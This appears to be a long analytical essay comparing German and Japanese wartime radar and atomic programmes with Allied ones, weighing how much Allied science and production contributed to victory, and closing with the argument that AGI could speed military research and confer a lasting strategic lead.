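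*The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the minutes of a German committee that first met on 22 February 1943, twenty days after the RAF lost an H2S radar near Rotterdam. The committee worked fast. By 19 May Telefunken had delivered four copies of the British magnetron, and by that summer German engineers had built about half a dozen copies of the whole radar.

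According to the minutes, the committee heard in May 1943 that the navy already had five early Naxos receivers, probably for trials, and in June it discussed a version for submarines. The U-boat command reportedly did not recognise the threat of centimetric radar until September. If both accounts are right, some of the navy's technical staff were preparing for the threat months earlier.

Making enough parts was harder. In July the Sanitas works, which normally made X-ray equipment, was producing ten magnetrons a week. At that rate, Germany would have needed more than two years to make magnetrons for the 1,256 gun-laying radars the US Army had ordered in a single batch. Good magnets, test equipment and several kinds of tube were also scarce. Around September the branch of Sanitas that made the magnetrons was destroyed, and the committee asked Telefunken to restart production at no more than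 five a month. Bauer blames bombing and a shortage of qualified engineers for the slow progress, and rejects the idea that German engineers did not understand the technology.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense judges that Germany had largely closed the technical gap in radar by late 1944. This can only be true of designs and prototypes, since the Berlin night fighter radar did not enter service until spring 1945. Germany also had too few aircraft to carry its advanced sets.

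### Japan's separate programmes

In 1926 Hidetsugu Yagi, a Japanese professor of electrical engineering, invented an antenna that uses a row of metal rods to direct radio waves into a beam. Britain and the United States used it in their early airborne radar. The Japanese forces did not realise its value for radar until 1942, when they examined British equipment captured at Singapore.

Japan's leaders became interested in radar largely through other countries' battles and their own defeats. In March 1941 British ships surprised an Italian squadron at night off Cape Matapan in Greece and sank two heavy cruisers and two destroyers. The Japanese navy credited radar alone, unaware that British codebreakers had revealed the Italian fleet's movements. That August it ordered a crash radar programme. The first Japanese ships with radar sailed to the Aleutian Islands in June 1942, but no Japanese ship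 at the Battle of Midway had it.

Radar might not have saved Japan's carriers at Midway, because the navy had no central place to combine reports and direct fighters, the fighters' radios were poor, and all aircraft shared one frequency. But Japanese crews could use radar well when they had it. On the night of 5 July 1943, in Kula Gulf in the Solomon Islands, a Japanese destroyer force with a single radar set detected American ships before they detected it and fired torpedoes from long range. The torpedoes sank an American destroyer, and the American commander blamed a submarine.

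Japan's army and navy ran separate research programmes, and each needed permission to pass information to the other. Manufacturers had to keep separate development and production sections for the two services. Both services built systems to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, but on different frequencies, and when they tried to agree on a standard, they lost the ability to tell the aircraft apart.

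Civilian scientists and engineers worked in separate groups on individual components and knew little about the rest of the radar. The services did not tell them how the equipment performed in combat and would not let them visit radar stations or board warships that carried their sets. Rad Lab researchers, by contrast, worked closely with one another and with the crews who used their radars.

Even with better organisation, Japan would have had few people and little equipment. By one estimate, it had only 5 to 10 per cent of the researchers that the United States considered necessary for a full radar programme, and it assigned many of them with little regard to their specialities. Good vacuum tubes were scarce, and by the end of 1944 bombing had destroyed or displaced about 80 per cent of Japan's capacity to make microwave equipment. At the end of the war, Japanese radar was roughly as good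 as British radar in 1940 or American radar in 1942.

### What each alliance shared

German help might have let Japan catch up somewhat, but Germany considered Japan a weak ally and feared that the Allies would capture any secrets it sent there. Even after relaxing its policy in late 1943, Germany shared only what it thought the Allies already knew. It gave Japan complete specifications for the Würzburg radar, but Japan built only three and put one into experimental use.

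According to the study, the two countries gained almost nothing technically from their alliance. This is slightly too strong, because a Japanese army mission went to Germany in December 1940 and brought back reports of Britain's pulsed radar. The army had been building sets that transmitted continuously, and it switched to pulses. But this was a small gain compared with the magnetron that the Tizard Mission brought to the United States.

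The Anglo-American exchange had its own failures. In 1941 Britain sent Washington the reports of its MAUD Committee, which found that an atomic bomb was feasible, but the head of the American uranium committee locked them in a safe. Churchill's government then ignored Roosevelt's offer to cooperate closely on a bomb. From December 1942 the Americans restricted what they told the British, and the two sides did not reach a new agreement until August 1943. Both countries could withstand some of these delays because they had strong research programmes of their own.

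### Rockets, jets and submarines

Older histories often describe science in Nazi Germany as neglected by ignorant leaders and crippled by infighting. Flachowsky thinks this picture comes partly from German academics who, after 1945, presented their work as a search for truth with no practical aim. This helped them avoid Allied bans on applied research and distance themselves from the regime. *„Wehrhaftmachung“ und „Kriegswichtigkeit“*, a study of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Metals Research, similarly finds that Nazi officials knew early how to use the institute for military purposes. The Western Allies later hired some of its researchers for their own military laboratories.

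German weapons are also evidence against the older view. The Me 262 jet fighter was in combat by the summer of 1944. The Type XXI submarine could travel at about 17 knots underwater, roughly twice as fast as earlier U-boats, though only two had begun war patrols when Germany surrendered.

The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion marks. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that this was about as heavy a burden on Germany's economy as the Manhattan Project was on America's. Early V-2s often exploded before impact because they overheated on re-entering the atmosphere. Engineers packed glass wool between the explosive and the rocket's outer wall, and about 70 per cent then reached the ground before exploding. Production passed 600 rockets a month. The programme used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers, about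 20,000 of whom died.

Germany could therefore invent new weapons, fix their faults and build them in quantity, so a general inability to innovate cannot explain its failure in centimetric radar.

### The atomic projects

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and when war broke out, Germany was the only country with an office devoted to the military uses of fission. By the winter of 1941–42, the German and American efforts had cost about the same and produced similar results. The German army then concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready during the war, just as the United States was deciding to build one.

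German scientists had not worked out how a bomb would function. At first most physicists imagined a bomb that used slow neutrons, because these split uranium-235 most easily. But slowing the neutrons requires a second material, and Niels Bohr expected the reaction to stop when that material became too hot to slow them. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, realised that nearly pure uranium-235 could explode using fast neutrons, and calculated that a bomb would need much less uranium than others had assumed. Popp and colleagues find no German equivalent of this work and conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme.

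The historian Mark Walker holds that German scientists did as much as they could with the materials and resources they had, but that the state never made the industrial effort needed to build an atomic bomb. Some of the scientists explained the failure differently. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker's book, describes conversations among ten of them that British officers secretly recorded in 1945. Werner Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had not wanted to succeed, which Erich Bagge, another of the ten, called absurd. The scientists had just heard about Hiroshima and had strong reasons to excuse their failure, so what they did before 1945 is better evidence.

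The Office of the Secretary of Defense considers Germany's lack of resources the most important reason for the failure. To test this, the table converts American costs to marks at the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar. The figures come from Popp and colleagues.

| Programme | Approximate cost in marks | Compared with the V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 10 million | 0.5% |
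| American plutonium works at Hanford | 1 billion | 50% |
| V-2 | 2 billion | 100% |
| American uranium plants at Oak Ridge | 3 billion | 150% |
| Whole Manhattan Project | 5 billion | 250% |

(Popp and colleagues say that Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2, but their own exchange rate gives one and a half times.)

Germany probably could not have afforded a uranium bomb, though it might have afforded a few plutonium bombs. But money alone would not have produced the plutonium. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt of power, and one bomb needed about 6 kilograms. The first American heavy-water reactor ran at 0.3 megawatts, so it would have needed about 73 years to make enough for one bomb. That reactor contained 6,300 kilograms of heavy water, more than four times as much as Heisenberg's last experiment in 1945. Popp and colleagues think Germany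 would have had to start a large programme by about mid-1940, and even then they rate its chances as very low.

Japan's atomic bomb projects were much smaller. Two scientists did most of the work on the army's project until March 1944, and it had fewer than fifteen full-time staff by early 1945. It failed to separate any uranium-235, and a navy project in Kyoto never built the centrifuge it needed. Many of the scientists thought no country could build a bomb during the war, and they valued the work partly because it kept young physicists out of the army. Germany promised Japan two tons of uranium ore, but one submarine carrying it sank and the other surrendered. A later claim that Japan tested a nuclear device in August 1945 is doubtful, and the historian Walter Grunden has questioned it, according to History News Network.

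### Comparing the explanations

The expulsion of scientists probably mattered most for the atomic bomb. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* puts the average loss at 14.3 per cent of German scholars and faculty, about 90 per cent of them dismissed on "racial" grounds. By 1942 some officials regretted it. *Record of a Conference Regarding the Reich Research Council, July 6, 1942*, reproduced in Hentschel (1996), includes the remark that officials "ought to be punishable" for rejecting a brilliant scientist on such grounds. Britain gained refugees such as Frisch and Peierls, though British officials barred them from radar work as security risks. But expulsion can't explain Germany's decision about centimetric waves, and Japan fell further behind without a comparable purge.

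Poor leadership is also only a partial explanation. Hitler dismissed atomic research as "Jewish physics", yet his government spent 2 billion marks on the V-2. German leaders funded new technology, but some of the projects they backed were less useful than the ones they neglected.

The expectation of a short war explains more of the German decisions. A radar that takes three years to develop can be used for three years of a six-year war, but is worthless in a war that ends after one. While Germany was winning, it seemed to have little need for long projects. In December 1941, as the war in the east went badly, the army ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. German leaders never believed for long that they both needed long projects and had the resources for them.

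Bombing and shortages of parts became severe too late to explain why Germany lost its lead, but they help explain why it couldn't recover. Its shortage of engineers began earlier and was partly self-inflicted, since the armed forces had sent radio specialists to the front. Poor organisation made both problems worse by wasting scarce people and factory space.

Japan probably fell behind mainly because it had too little industry and too few trained people. A unified programme might have produced useful radar a year or two earlier, but it could hardly have matched the United States. Rivalry between the army and navy did more damage than it would have in a richer country, which could have afforded some duplication.

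### The Pentagon's lessons

The 2015 study was written for the director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. Recent American wars had been too short for new weapons to matter much, and the study looks to the Second World War for advice on a longer one. It draws nine lessons, including that governments should direct large projects centrally, support them at the highest level, work with allies, limit secrecy and rivalry between the services, and avoid complacency.

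Four countries are too few to establish so many lessons. If each country has a 50 per cent chance of having some irrelevant feature, the chance that both Allied countries have it and both Axis countries lack it is 1 in 16. A researcher who looks at 50 such features should therefore expect about three to fit this pattern by luck. The effects of real differences are also hard to separate. The United States had both far more industry and better coordination than Japan, and comparing outcomes can't show which mattered more.

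The study's choice of technologies is another weakness, since the Allies came out ahead in both radar and atomic weapons. Studying rockets or jet aircraft might have led to different lessons. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis on how long technological leads last, would not be an independent check because it also uses early warning radar and atomic weapons, along with stealth. The study also leaves out the Soviet Union. Plokhy discusses the Soviet atomic project alongside those of Germany and Japan in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. The Soviet Union was extremely secretive and still built a bomb by 1949, so it would be a useful test of the lesson about secrecy.

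Some of the study's own evidence counts against its claims that applied research and frequent experiments work better than pure research, and that Germany put too much emphasis on theory. Germany gave up centimetric research to improve radar that already worked, and its atomic project lacked a basic theory of the bomb. The January 1939 decision was also an example of central direction, and it stopped the most promising line of research. Central direction seems to have helped the Allies mainly when it provided money and people for several approaches at once.

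The lessons about rivalry and contact with users are more convincing because the study shows how the damage happened. Engineers who couldn't board warships couldn't see why their radar failed at sea, and the two services couldn't identify each other's aircraft because their equipment was incompatible.

The best evidence for the study's last lesson, that better equipment is not enough, is the US Navy's own record before and after it changed how it used radar. From August to November 1942 it had better radar than the Japanese navy, and on more ships, but it suffered heavy losses in five major night battles around Guadalcanal. In January 1943 it began to set up combat information centers on its ships, where officers combined radar with reports from other sources. In October 1944 American ships decisively won a night battle in the Surigao Strait, in the Philippines. They also had more experience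 and much greater strength by then, so the new centers were not the only reason for the victory.

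## How much did Allied science contribute to winning the war?

Science may have saved the Allies lives and resources, shortened the war or decided who won it. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

The evidence that Allied scientific methods saved lives or ships is strong. Comparing similar cases with and without a method is enough to show this. Convoys with air cover lost far fewer ships than convoys without it, and anti-aircraft guns did much better against the V-1 after they moved to the coast with new equipment.

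It is harder to prove that science shortened the war, because that requires evidence that it eased whatever constraint was delaying the Allies. If an invasion has to wait until June for landing craft, a device that saves a thousand lorries in March is useful but does not bring the invasion forward.

Science decided the war only if the Allies would have lost, or accepted a much worse peace, had they put the same people and money into something else. Without centimetric radar, for example, a navy could have built more escorts. Gross and Sampat call OSRD's advances instrumental to the Allied victory but do not estimate how much difference those advances made.

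### The exchange rate against U-boats

The Battle of the Atlantic is the best test, because radar, codebreaking and operations research all played a part in it and the records are good. The usual measure is the exchange rate, the number of merchant ships sunk for each U-boat lost. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, codebreaking, operations research, ASV radar and Leigh Lights had together reduced the rate to 0.8 by the spring of 1943.

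That date seems a few months too early. The rates in the table come from the totals in *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's study. They are worldwide and include Italian and Japanese submarines.

| Period | Merchant ships sunk by submarines | Submarines lost | Ships per submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 to June 1940 | 256 | 32 | 8.0 |
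| July 1940 to March 1941 | 379 | 28 | 13.5 |
| April to December 1941 | 325 | 42 | 7.7 |
| January to September 1942 | 878 | 76 | 11.6 |
| October 1942 to June 1943 | 603 | 180 | 3.4 |
| July 1943 to May 1944 | 192 | 252 | 0.8 |
| June 1944 to April 1945 | 117 | 269 | 0.4 |

In May 1943, when the U-boats gave up the main North Atlantic convoy routes, the Allies lost 50 ships worldwide and sank 44 submarines, or about 1.1 ships lost per submarine sunk (*Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, another chapter of the study). July was the first month in which the Allies sank more submarines than they lost merchant ships to submarines (*Aircraft Defeat U-Boats Attempted Come-Back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*, the next chapter).

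The rate looked better in the North Atlantic alone. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a secret US Navy study from the early 1950s, puts it at 3.6 in February 1943, 8.0 in March, 2.0 in April and 0.56 in May. The combined rate for April and May is 0.9, so the figure of 0.8 may describe the North Atlantic alone. Monthly rates also fluctuate sharply. The Allies sank only six U-boats there in March, and sinking three more would have lowered the rate to 5.3.

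McCue also gives a figure of 0.8, but his is for U-boats per ship. His rate for convoy battles rises from about 0.2 in January 1942 to 0.8 in January 1944, so ships per U-boat fall from about five to 1.25.

The exchange rate, the number of ships lost per submarine sunk, can be a poor measure of technology's effect. It got worse in 1942, even though most of Coastal Command's aircraft already had ASV radar, because the U-boats had found ships sailing alone off the American coast. It can also get worse while the Allies are doing better. In October 1943 they lost 20 ships and sank 27 submarines, a rate of 0.7. In December they lost only 13 ships, none of them on the North Atlantic convoy routes, but the U-boats were staying submerged and the Allies sank seven, so the rate rose to 1.9.

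Over the whole war, Axis submarines sank three merchant ships for each submarine lost. Sternhell and Thorndike call this profitable for the Axis, especially as the Allies also had to spend heavily on escorts and aircraft. The Axis still lost the campaign because it failed to cut Britain's supplies.

### Ships built and ships lost

For Britain, the balance between shipbuilding and losses mattered more than the exchange rate. The table gives monthly averages for Allied and neutral shipping, in thousands of gross tons, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

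| Period | Lost to submarines | Lost from all causes | Built | Change in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 1941 | 175 | 362 | 175 | −187 |
| January to September 1942 | 508 | 704 | 515 | −189 |
| October 1942 to June 1943 | 394 | 491 | 1,026 | +535 |
| July 1943 to May 1944 | 105 | 183 | 1,160 | +977 |

Between the second period and the last, the monthly balance improved by 1,166,000 tons. Extra building accounted for 645,000 tons of that, or 55 per cent, and lower losses for the rest. The two can fairly be added because a ton built and a ton saved change the size of the fleet by the same amount.

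If submarines had gone on sinking ships at the 1942 rate, the fleet would still have grown by about 570,000 tons a month from July 1943. If losses had fallen as they did but shipbuilding had stayed at its 1941 level, the fleet would have shrunk slightly. So by the middle of 1943 the shipyards could probably have kept the Allies from losing the war at sea without any further improvement in weapons. Even in March 1943, the worst month for the main North Atlantic convoys, about 95 per cent of the ships got across safely.

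The tonnage figures leave out the crews and cargoes lost with the ships. They also cover the whole world, and a new ship in the Pacific did not help Britain.

Shipping figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer the Allies would have needed to build up their merchant fleet if sinkings had not fallen. If sinkings had stayed at the 1942 rate from July 1943, the fleet would have reached about 42.4 million tons at the end of May 1944 instead of in about the middle of January. That delay of four and a half months could have pushed the Normandy landings from June into the autumn, when the Channel is often too rough, and so into 1945. But merchant shipping may not have determined the date of the landings, since landing craft were also scarce. Science also doesn't account for the whole fall in sinkings, much of which came from putting ships into convoys.

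### Why the credit is hard to divide

Several things reduced the losses to U-boats, and their effects multiplied one another. Suppose that aircraft sink one U-boat a month, that better radar would double the number they find, and that better depth charges would triple the share of attacks that succeed. Radar alone would add one sinking a month, and depth charges alone would add two. Together they would raise the total to six, a gain of five, so two of the additional sinkings would depend on having both improvements.

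Working backwards gives different shares. Removing radar cuts the total from six U-boats to three, and removing the new depth charges instead cuts it to two. These reductions add up to seven, more than the whole gain of five. Radar's contribution could therefore be anything from one U-boat to three. Taking the average gives radar two and depth charges three, which adds up to five, but this is only a convention for sharing credit.

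The same problem appears in the real figures. Between the first nine months of 1942 and the next nine, the number of submarines aircraft sank each month rose from 2.2 to 9.3, a little over fourfold. The share of air attacks that sank a submarine rose from 3 to 10 per cent. This implies that the number of attacks rose by only about a quarter, though the estimate is rough because the percentages cover only the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Most of the gain seems to have come from better attacks rather than more of them. But radar helped crews catch U-boats on the surface, where they were easiest to sink, so some of its benefit would also appear as a higher success rate per attack.

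### Codebreaking

The effect of codebreaking is easiest to measure on the German side. The Operations Evaluation Group studied 266 North Atlantic convoys that sailed between July 1942 and March 1944. U-boats found 49 per cent of the convoys on which German codebreakers had supplied timely information, and 26 per cent of the others. After adjustment for the number of U-boats and convoys at sea, the information made U-boats about two-thirds more likely to find a convoy.

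U-boats sank 162 ships from the convoys that German codebreakers had compromised. If two-fifths of the U-boats' contacts with those convoys depended on codebreaking, the Allies lost about 65 ships because of it. This fits the estimate of more than 60 in *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications*, another US Navy report. The Allies largely ended the problem in June 1943 by changing their cipher.

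Allied codebreaking is much harder to assess. From March 1943 the Allies read a U-boat group's orders in good time in 20 cases, and the group found a convoy in 16 of them. In another 17 cases they read the orders too late or not at all, and the group found a convoy in 15. This small difference proves very little, because a diversion might have kept a group searching empty sea for days while other convoys passed safely, and these figures would not include that benefit. The number of decoded orders is also a poor measure, since U-boat headquarters tended to send more orders when its boats were finding few convoys.

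Individual cases are more convincing. On 24 May 1943 Dönitz ordered nearly all his U-boats out of the North Atlantic, and two days later he told 17 of them to form a patrol line south-west of the Azores. The Allies read the first order the next day and the second on 3 June. They diverted the threatened convoys, and the U-boats found none of them that month. The Allies could also move their escort carriers, small aircraft carriers that had been protecting the northern convoys, to hunt the U-boats farther south.

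The study also compares the winter of 1943–44 with the second half of 1942. For a given number of U-boats and convoys at sea, contacts had fallen by about a third and sinkings by 85 per cent, so each contact led to less than a quarter as many sinkings. This suggests that defending convoys after U-boats had found them mattered more than hiding the convoys. But codebreaking also helped the Allies decide which convoys needed more protection, so it deserves some credit for the defence as well.

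### Aircraft, escorts and tankers

*Numbers are Essential*, a study of the convoy battles, argues that reinforcements defeated the U-boats' wolf packs. The number of very-long-range aircraft grew from about 20 in February 1943 to more than 30 in April. By then the Allies also had five support groups of warships that could go to help a threatened convoy. The timing supports this explanation, because the exchange rate in the North Atlantic improved fourteenfold between March and May, which is very fast for a new invention to take effect. Of the 60 U-boats sunk there from February to May, surface ships sank 27, land-based aircraft 30 and carrier aircraft three.

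The effect of having more escorts and aircraft is hard to separate from the effect of better equipment, though. Convoy SC 107 lost 15 ships to 16 U-boats in November 1942. Its six escorts spent several nights without help from aircraft or other warships, but they also lacked centimetric radar and equipment for taking bearings on U-boats' radio messages. The convoy is therefore as good an example of the effects of poor equipment as of too few escorts and aircraft.

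The battle around Convoy ONS 5 the following May is better evidence that equipment mattered. About 40 U-boats gathered around the convoy and sank 12 ships on 5 May. That night, in fog, about eight escorts fought off some 24 attacks without losing a ship. They sank at least five U-boats over the whole battle. Radar probably made a large difference that night, because it worked in fog that lookouts couldn't see through.

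McCue used his model of U-boat movements to estimate what would have happened without some of these defences. The table compares several hypothetical campaigns with the model's standard result of 1,703 merchant ships sunk in the 25 months from January 1942.

| Imaginary campaign | Change in merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|
| No convoy escorts | +80 |
| No Biscay patrols, and U-boats cross on the surface | +145 |
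| Germany uses advanced Type XXI submarines throughout | +254 |
| Twice as many tanker submarines | +347 |
| No tanker submarines | −484 |

The figure for escorts is almost certainly too low, because the model seems to count only the U-boats that escorts sank, not the attacks they prevented. The figure for the patrols depends on what the Germans would have done without them. If U-boats had crossed the Bay of Biscay submerged even without the patrols, the patrols would have saved fewer than 2 per cent of the ships at risk in the model.

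Tanker submarines make such a large difference in the model because they let other U-boats stay at sea longer. HistoryNet describes how the American escort carrier *Bogue* caught *U-118* at a refuelling rendezvous after codebreakers worked out where to send the carrier. Operations researchers had persuaded the Navy that the tankers were worth attacking, even at the risk of revealing that the Allies could read German messages. HistoryNet says operations research "pulled it all together", but the advice would have been useless without the decoded message or the carrier, with its aircraft and trained crews.

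German mistakes probably helped too. In a thesis using computer simulations of wolf-pack attacks, Lloyd found that each U-boat sank far more ships, and fewer U-boats were lost, when the pack attacked all at once instead of individually. Lloyd thinks these tactics could have brought the Axis a temporary victory in the Atlantic in 1942–43. The result may overstate the benefit, since real crews would have had to coordinate by radio, giving the escorts more signals to trace.

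Shipbuilding can have its own share of the credit, because a new ship adds to the fleet regardless of what happens to the other ships. A precise percentage for any of the other causes would suggest more accuracy than is possible.

### The case for mass production

Historians have had a similar argument about the whole war. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Paul Kennedy puts great weight on the size of the Allied economies. The munitions figures in this table come from his book, in billions of dollars at 1944 prices. The rounded figures for aircraft and naval vessels come from Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995).

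| Output in 1943 | Aircraft | Major naval vessels | Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86,000 | 2,700 | $37.5 billion |
| Soviet Union | 35,000 | 13 | $13.9 billion |
| Britain | 26,000 | 220 | $11.1 billion |
| Germany | 25,000 | 270 (U-boats only) | $13.8 billion |
| Japan | 17,000 | 120 | $4.5 billion |

The three Allies built three and a half times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan and had about the same lead in munitions. The ship figures are harder to compare because a landing ship and a battleship each count as one.

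An advantage in numbers can matter more than an equal advantage in quality. In 1916 the British engineer F. W. Lanchester considered two forces in which everyone can fire at everyone else. Suppose one side has *A* aircraft that each destroy *a* enemy aircraft per day, and the other has *B* aircraft that each destroy *b*. The first side loses *bB* aircraft per day and the second loses *aA*. They lose the same proportion of their strength when *bB*/*A* = *aA*/*B*, or *aA*² = *bB*². A force's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of each aircraft and to the square of the number of aircraft. A force outnumbered 3.5 to one would need aircraft about 12 times as effective to match its enemy.

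Real battles seldom fit these conditions. U-boats and convoys did not, since most of them never met. McCue also points out that a well-known test of the rule, on the battle of Iwo Jima, had daily figures only for the American troops. The analyst had to choose the other values to fit the rule, so the close match is weak evidence for it.

In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Adam Tooze argues that Germany was short of oil, food, labour and raw materials and could never have matched the combined economies of its enemies. If he is right, better German radar might have made the war longer and bloodier without changing who won.

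### The case for science

Overy does not think the Allies' output made their victory inevitable. Germany had beaten France in 1940, even though France and Britain together had large economies and plenty of weapons. The Allies had to learn to use their resources well, and Overy thinks technology, organisation, leadership and morale all played a part in that.

The U-boat war is also hard to explain by numbers alone. Germany's ocean-going U-boat fleet grew from about 200 at the start of 1942 to about 400 in May 1944, while the number of merchant ships sunk by Axis submarines fell from 98 a month to about 17. The Allies had more escorts and aircraft by then, but they had also made the ordinary U-boat obsolete.

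Kennedy came closer to making the case for innovation in *Engineers of Victory* (2013), which is about the scientists, engineers and middle-ranking officers who solved problems such as getting convoys across the Atlantic. Much of the book is about how people combined things that already existed, and he does not credit the victory to any one device.

David Edgerton is more sceptical about how much the famous scientists contributed. In *Britain's War Machine* (2011) he describes Britain as a rich country with a large arms industry, and he rejects the picture of a weak island saved by a few brilliant academics. Much of Britain's new technology came from firms and the government's own establishments. Edgerton still considers invention important, but he credits it to a wider group.

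Phillips O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* (2015) reports that Germany and Japan put far more of their production into aircraft and ships than into tanks, and that the Allies destroyed much of their equipment before it reached a battlefield. This makes the war in the air and at sea more important than most accounts allow, and Western science was applied mostly there. But the bombing and the blockade also needed enormous numbers of aircraft and ships, so O'Brien's evidence supports the case for production just as much as the case for science.

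### The Soviet Union

The strongest evidence against the view that science decided the war comes from the Soviet Union, which did most of the land fighting against Germany without a research system comparable to OSRD. The Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941 and had destroyed an entire German army at Stalingrad by February 1943. At that point, centimetric ASV was only just reaching aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, and the Western Allies were more than a year from landing in Normandy.

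Soviet factories concentrated on making large numbers of a few good weapons. By Overy's figures, the Soviet Union had about 8 million tonnes of steel in 1943 and made 24,000 tanks, while Germany had 30 million tonnes and made 17,000. The main Soviet tank, the T-34, was a pre-war design, and engineers spent much of the war making it quicker and cheaper to build. This was also innovation, but it came from factories and design bureaus rather than a central agency for civilian science.

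Western science and industry helped the Soviet Union. Convoys brought it lorries, radios and food, and the bombing of Germany kept fighters and anti-aircraft guns away from the eastern front. But most of this help arrived after the battle for Moscow, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union survived 1941.

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, including millions of civilians and prisoners whom German forces deliberately killed or starved, so the total should not be attributed to its lack of an OSRD. The Soviet case shows that a country could defeat most of the German army without that kind of research system if it had enough soldiers, space and factories.

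### How production and invention depended on each other

McCue estimates that an average merchant ship could carry enough to supply a division of 10,000 men for ten days. The 145 ships that the Biscay patrols may have saved could have supplied four divisions for a year, if all of them had been fully loaded and heading the right way.

Invention depended just as heavily on the factories. Many of the very-long-range aircraft that protected mid-Atlantic convoys were Liberators, American bombers already in mass production, fitted with extra fuel tanks. The Allies also put flight decks on some merchant ships so that each could carry four aircraft. These fairly simple changes were possible because American and British industry was producing so many ships and aircraft.

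Germany's Type XXI submarine was a much more ambitious invention, but production difficulties kept it out of the war until the very end. In McCue's model, using it from the start of 1942 would have added only 254 ships to Allied losses. At 5,000 tons each, that is little more than a month of Allied shipbuilding in 1943. McCue thinks the real effect might have been greater, because the new submarines would probably have been deadlier against convoys, but it would have had to be many times greater to offset Allied shipbuilding.

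Allied science probably shortened the war. Shipping figures suggest that it saved a matter of months in the Atlantic, and there is no good estimate for the war as a whole. The atomic bomb may also have hastened Japan's surrender, but by then Japan had no realistic chance of winning.

The claim that science decided the war is strongest for the summer of 1940, when neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was fighting Germany. Without radar and the air defence system that used it, Britain might have lost control of its skies and made peace. Even then, a German invasion would have had to get past the Royal Navy. The claim is much harder to defend for 1943 onward, because by then the Allies had a large lead in production.

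### OSRD's effect after the war

Economists have measured OSRD's effect on American invention in peacetime better than its effect on the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, used data on all the inventions OSRD funded. They found that its spending helped create clusters of high-technology firms and jobs around the country, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies OSRD had supported.

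They think the clusters lasted because inventors and firms benefit from being near others in the same field. Continued government funding is a less likely explanation, since preliminary evidence shows the effects were no stronger in places with more government-funded patents after the war.

The war also held back some invention. From 1940 the Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret. At the height of the war, these orders covered more than half of patent applications in some fields and up to 90 per cent in a few. Gross found that firms that did not supply the government moved away from the affected subjects, and that secrecy made it harder for others to build on the inventions.

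Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020) reports economists' finding that by 1970 American patenting was more than 50 per cent higher than British or French patenting, relative to pre-war levels. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) cannot account for all of that difference, because the war had done far more damage to Britain and France than to the United States.

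None of this measures OSRD's effect on the war. The main results come from comparing parts of the United States that did a lot of OSRD research with parts that did little. Suppose radar shortened the war by six months. Boston, which had the Rad Lab, and a town with no OSRD contracts would both have gained six months of peace, so comparing them would show no effect.

Patents are also a poor measure of military value. The advice to sail larger convoys saved ships but produced no patent. A drug or device finished too late for the war can still count in full in a patent tally.

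## Why is AGI said to offer the same kind of advantage?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Research is cognitive work, so a country with AGI could in principle add the equivalent of vast numbers of scientists and engineers without having to train people. Some writers expect this to give the country a military advantage, because it would keep developing new weapons and methods faster than rivals could counter them.

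### From research to military power

The argument has four steps:

1. AI does the work of scientists and engineers.
2. Research speeds up, because AI researchers are quick to copy and never need rest.
3. Military technology advances faster.
4. The leading country gains an edge that its rivals can't close in time.

AI already does some research, so the first step is the least speculative. The other steps don't necessarily follow from it. Research could speed up, for example, without new weapons reaching the forces much sooner.

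Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best people, advancing military technology by a century in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could be just as decisive.

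A two-year lead could grow into one of decades if research became fast enough. Suppose AI makes a country's military research ten times faster, and its rival gets the same AI two years later. In those two years, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 20 years at the old pace, while the rival makes only two years' worth, so the gap is 18 years. From then on both move at the same faster speed, and the leader has about 22 months to use each invention before its rival develops it too.

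The Gulf War may be a poor guide to a war between equals. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that armies without modern technology should not fight conventional wars against the best armies. But he expects AGI to bring much smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks it.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a more cautious version of the argument. In its hypothetical example, by 2030 AI is making undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 a navy could have sensors otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose nuclear missiles deter an attack only if an enemy can't find the submarines. Before the last of them first went on patrol, the science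 of finding it would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of its service life.

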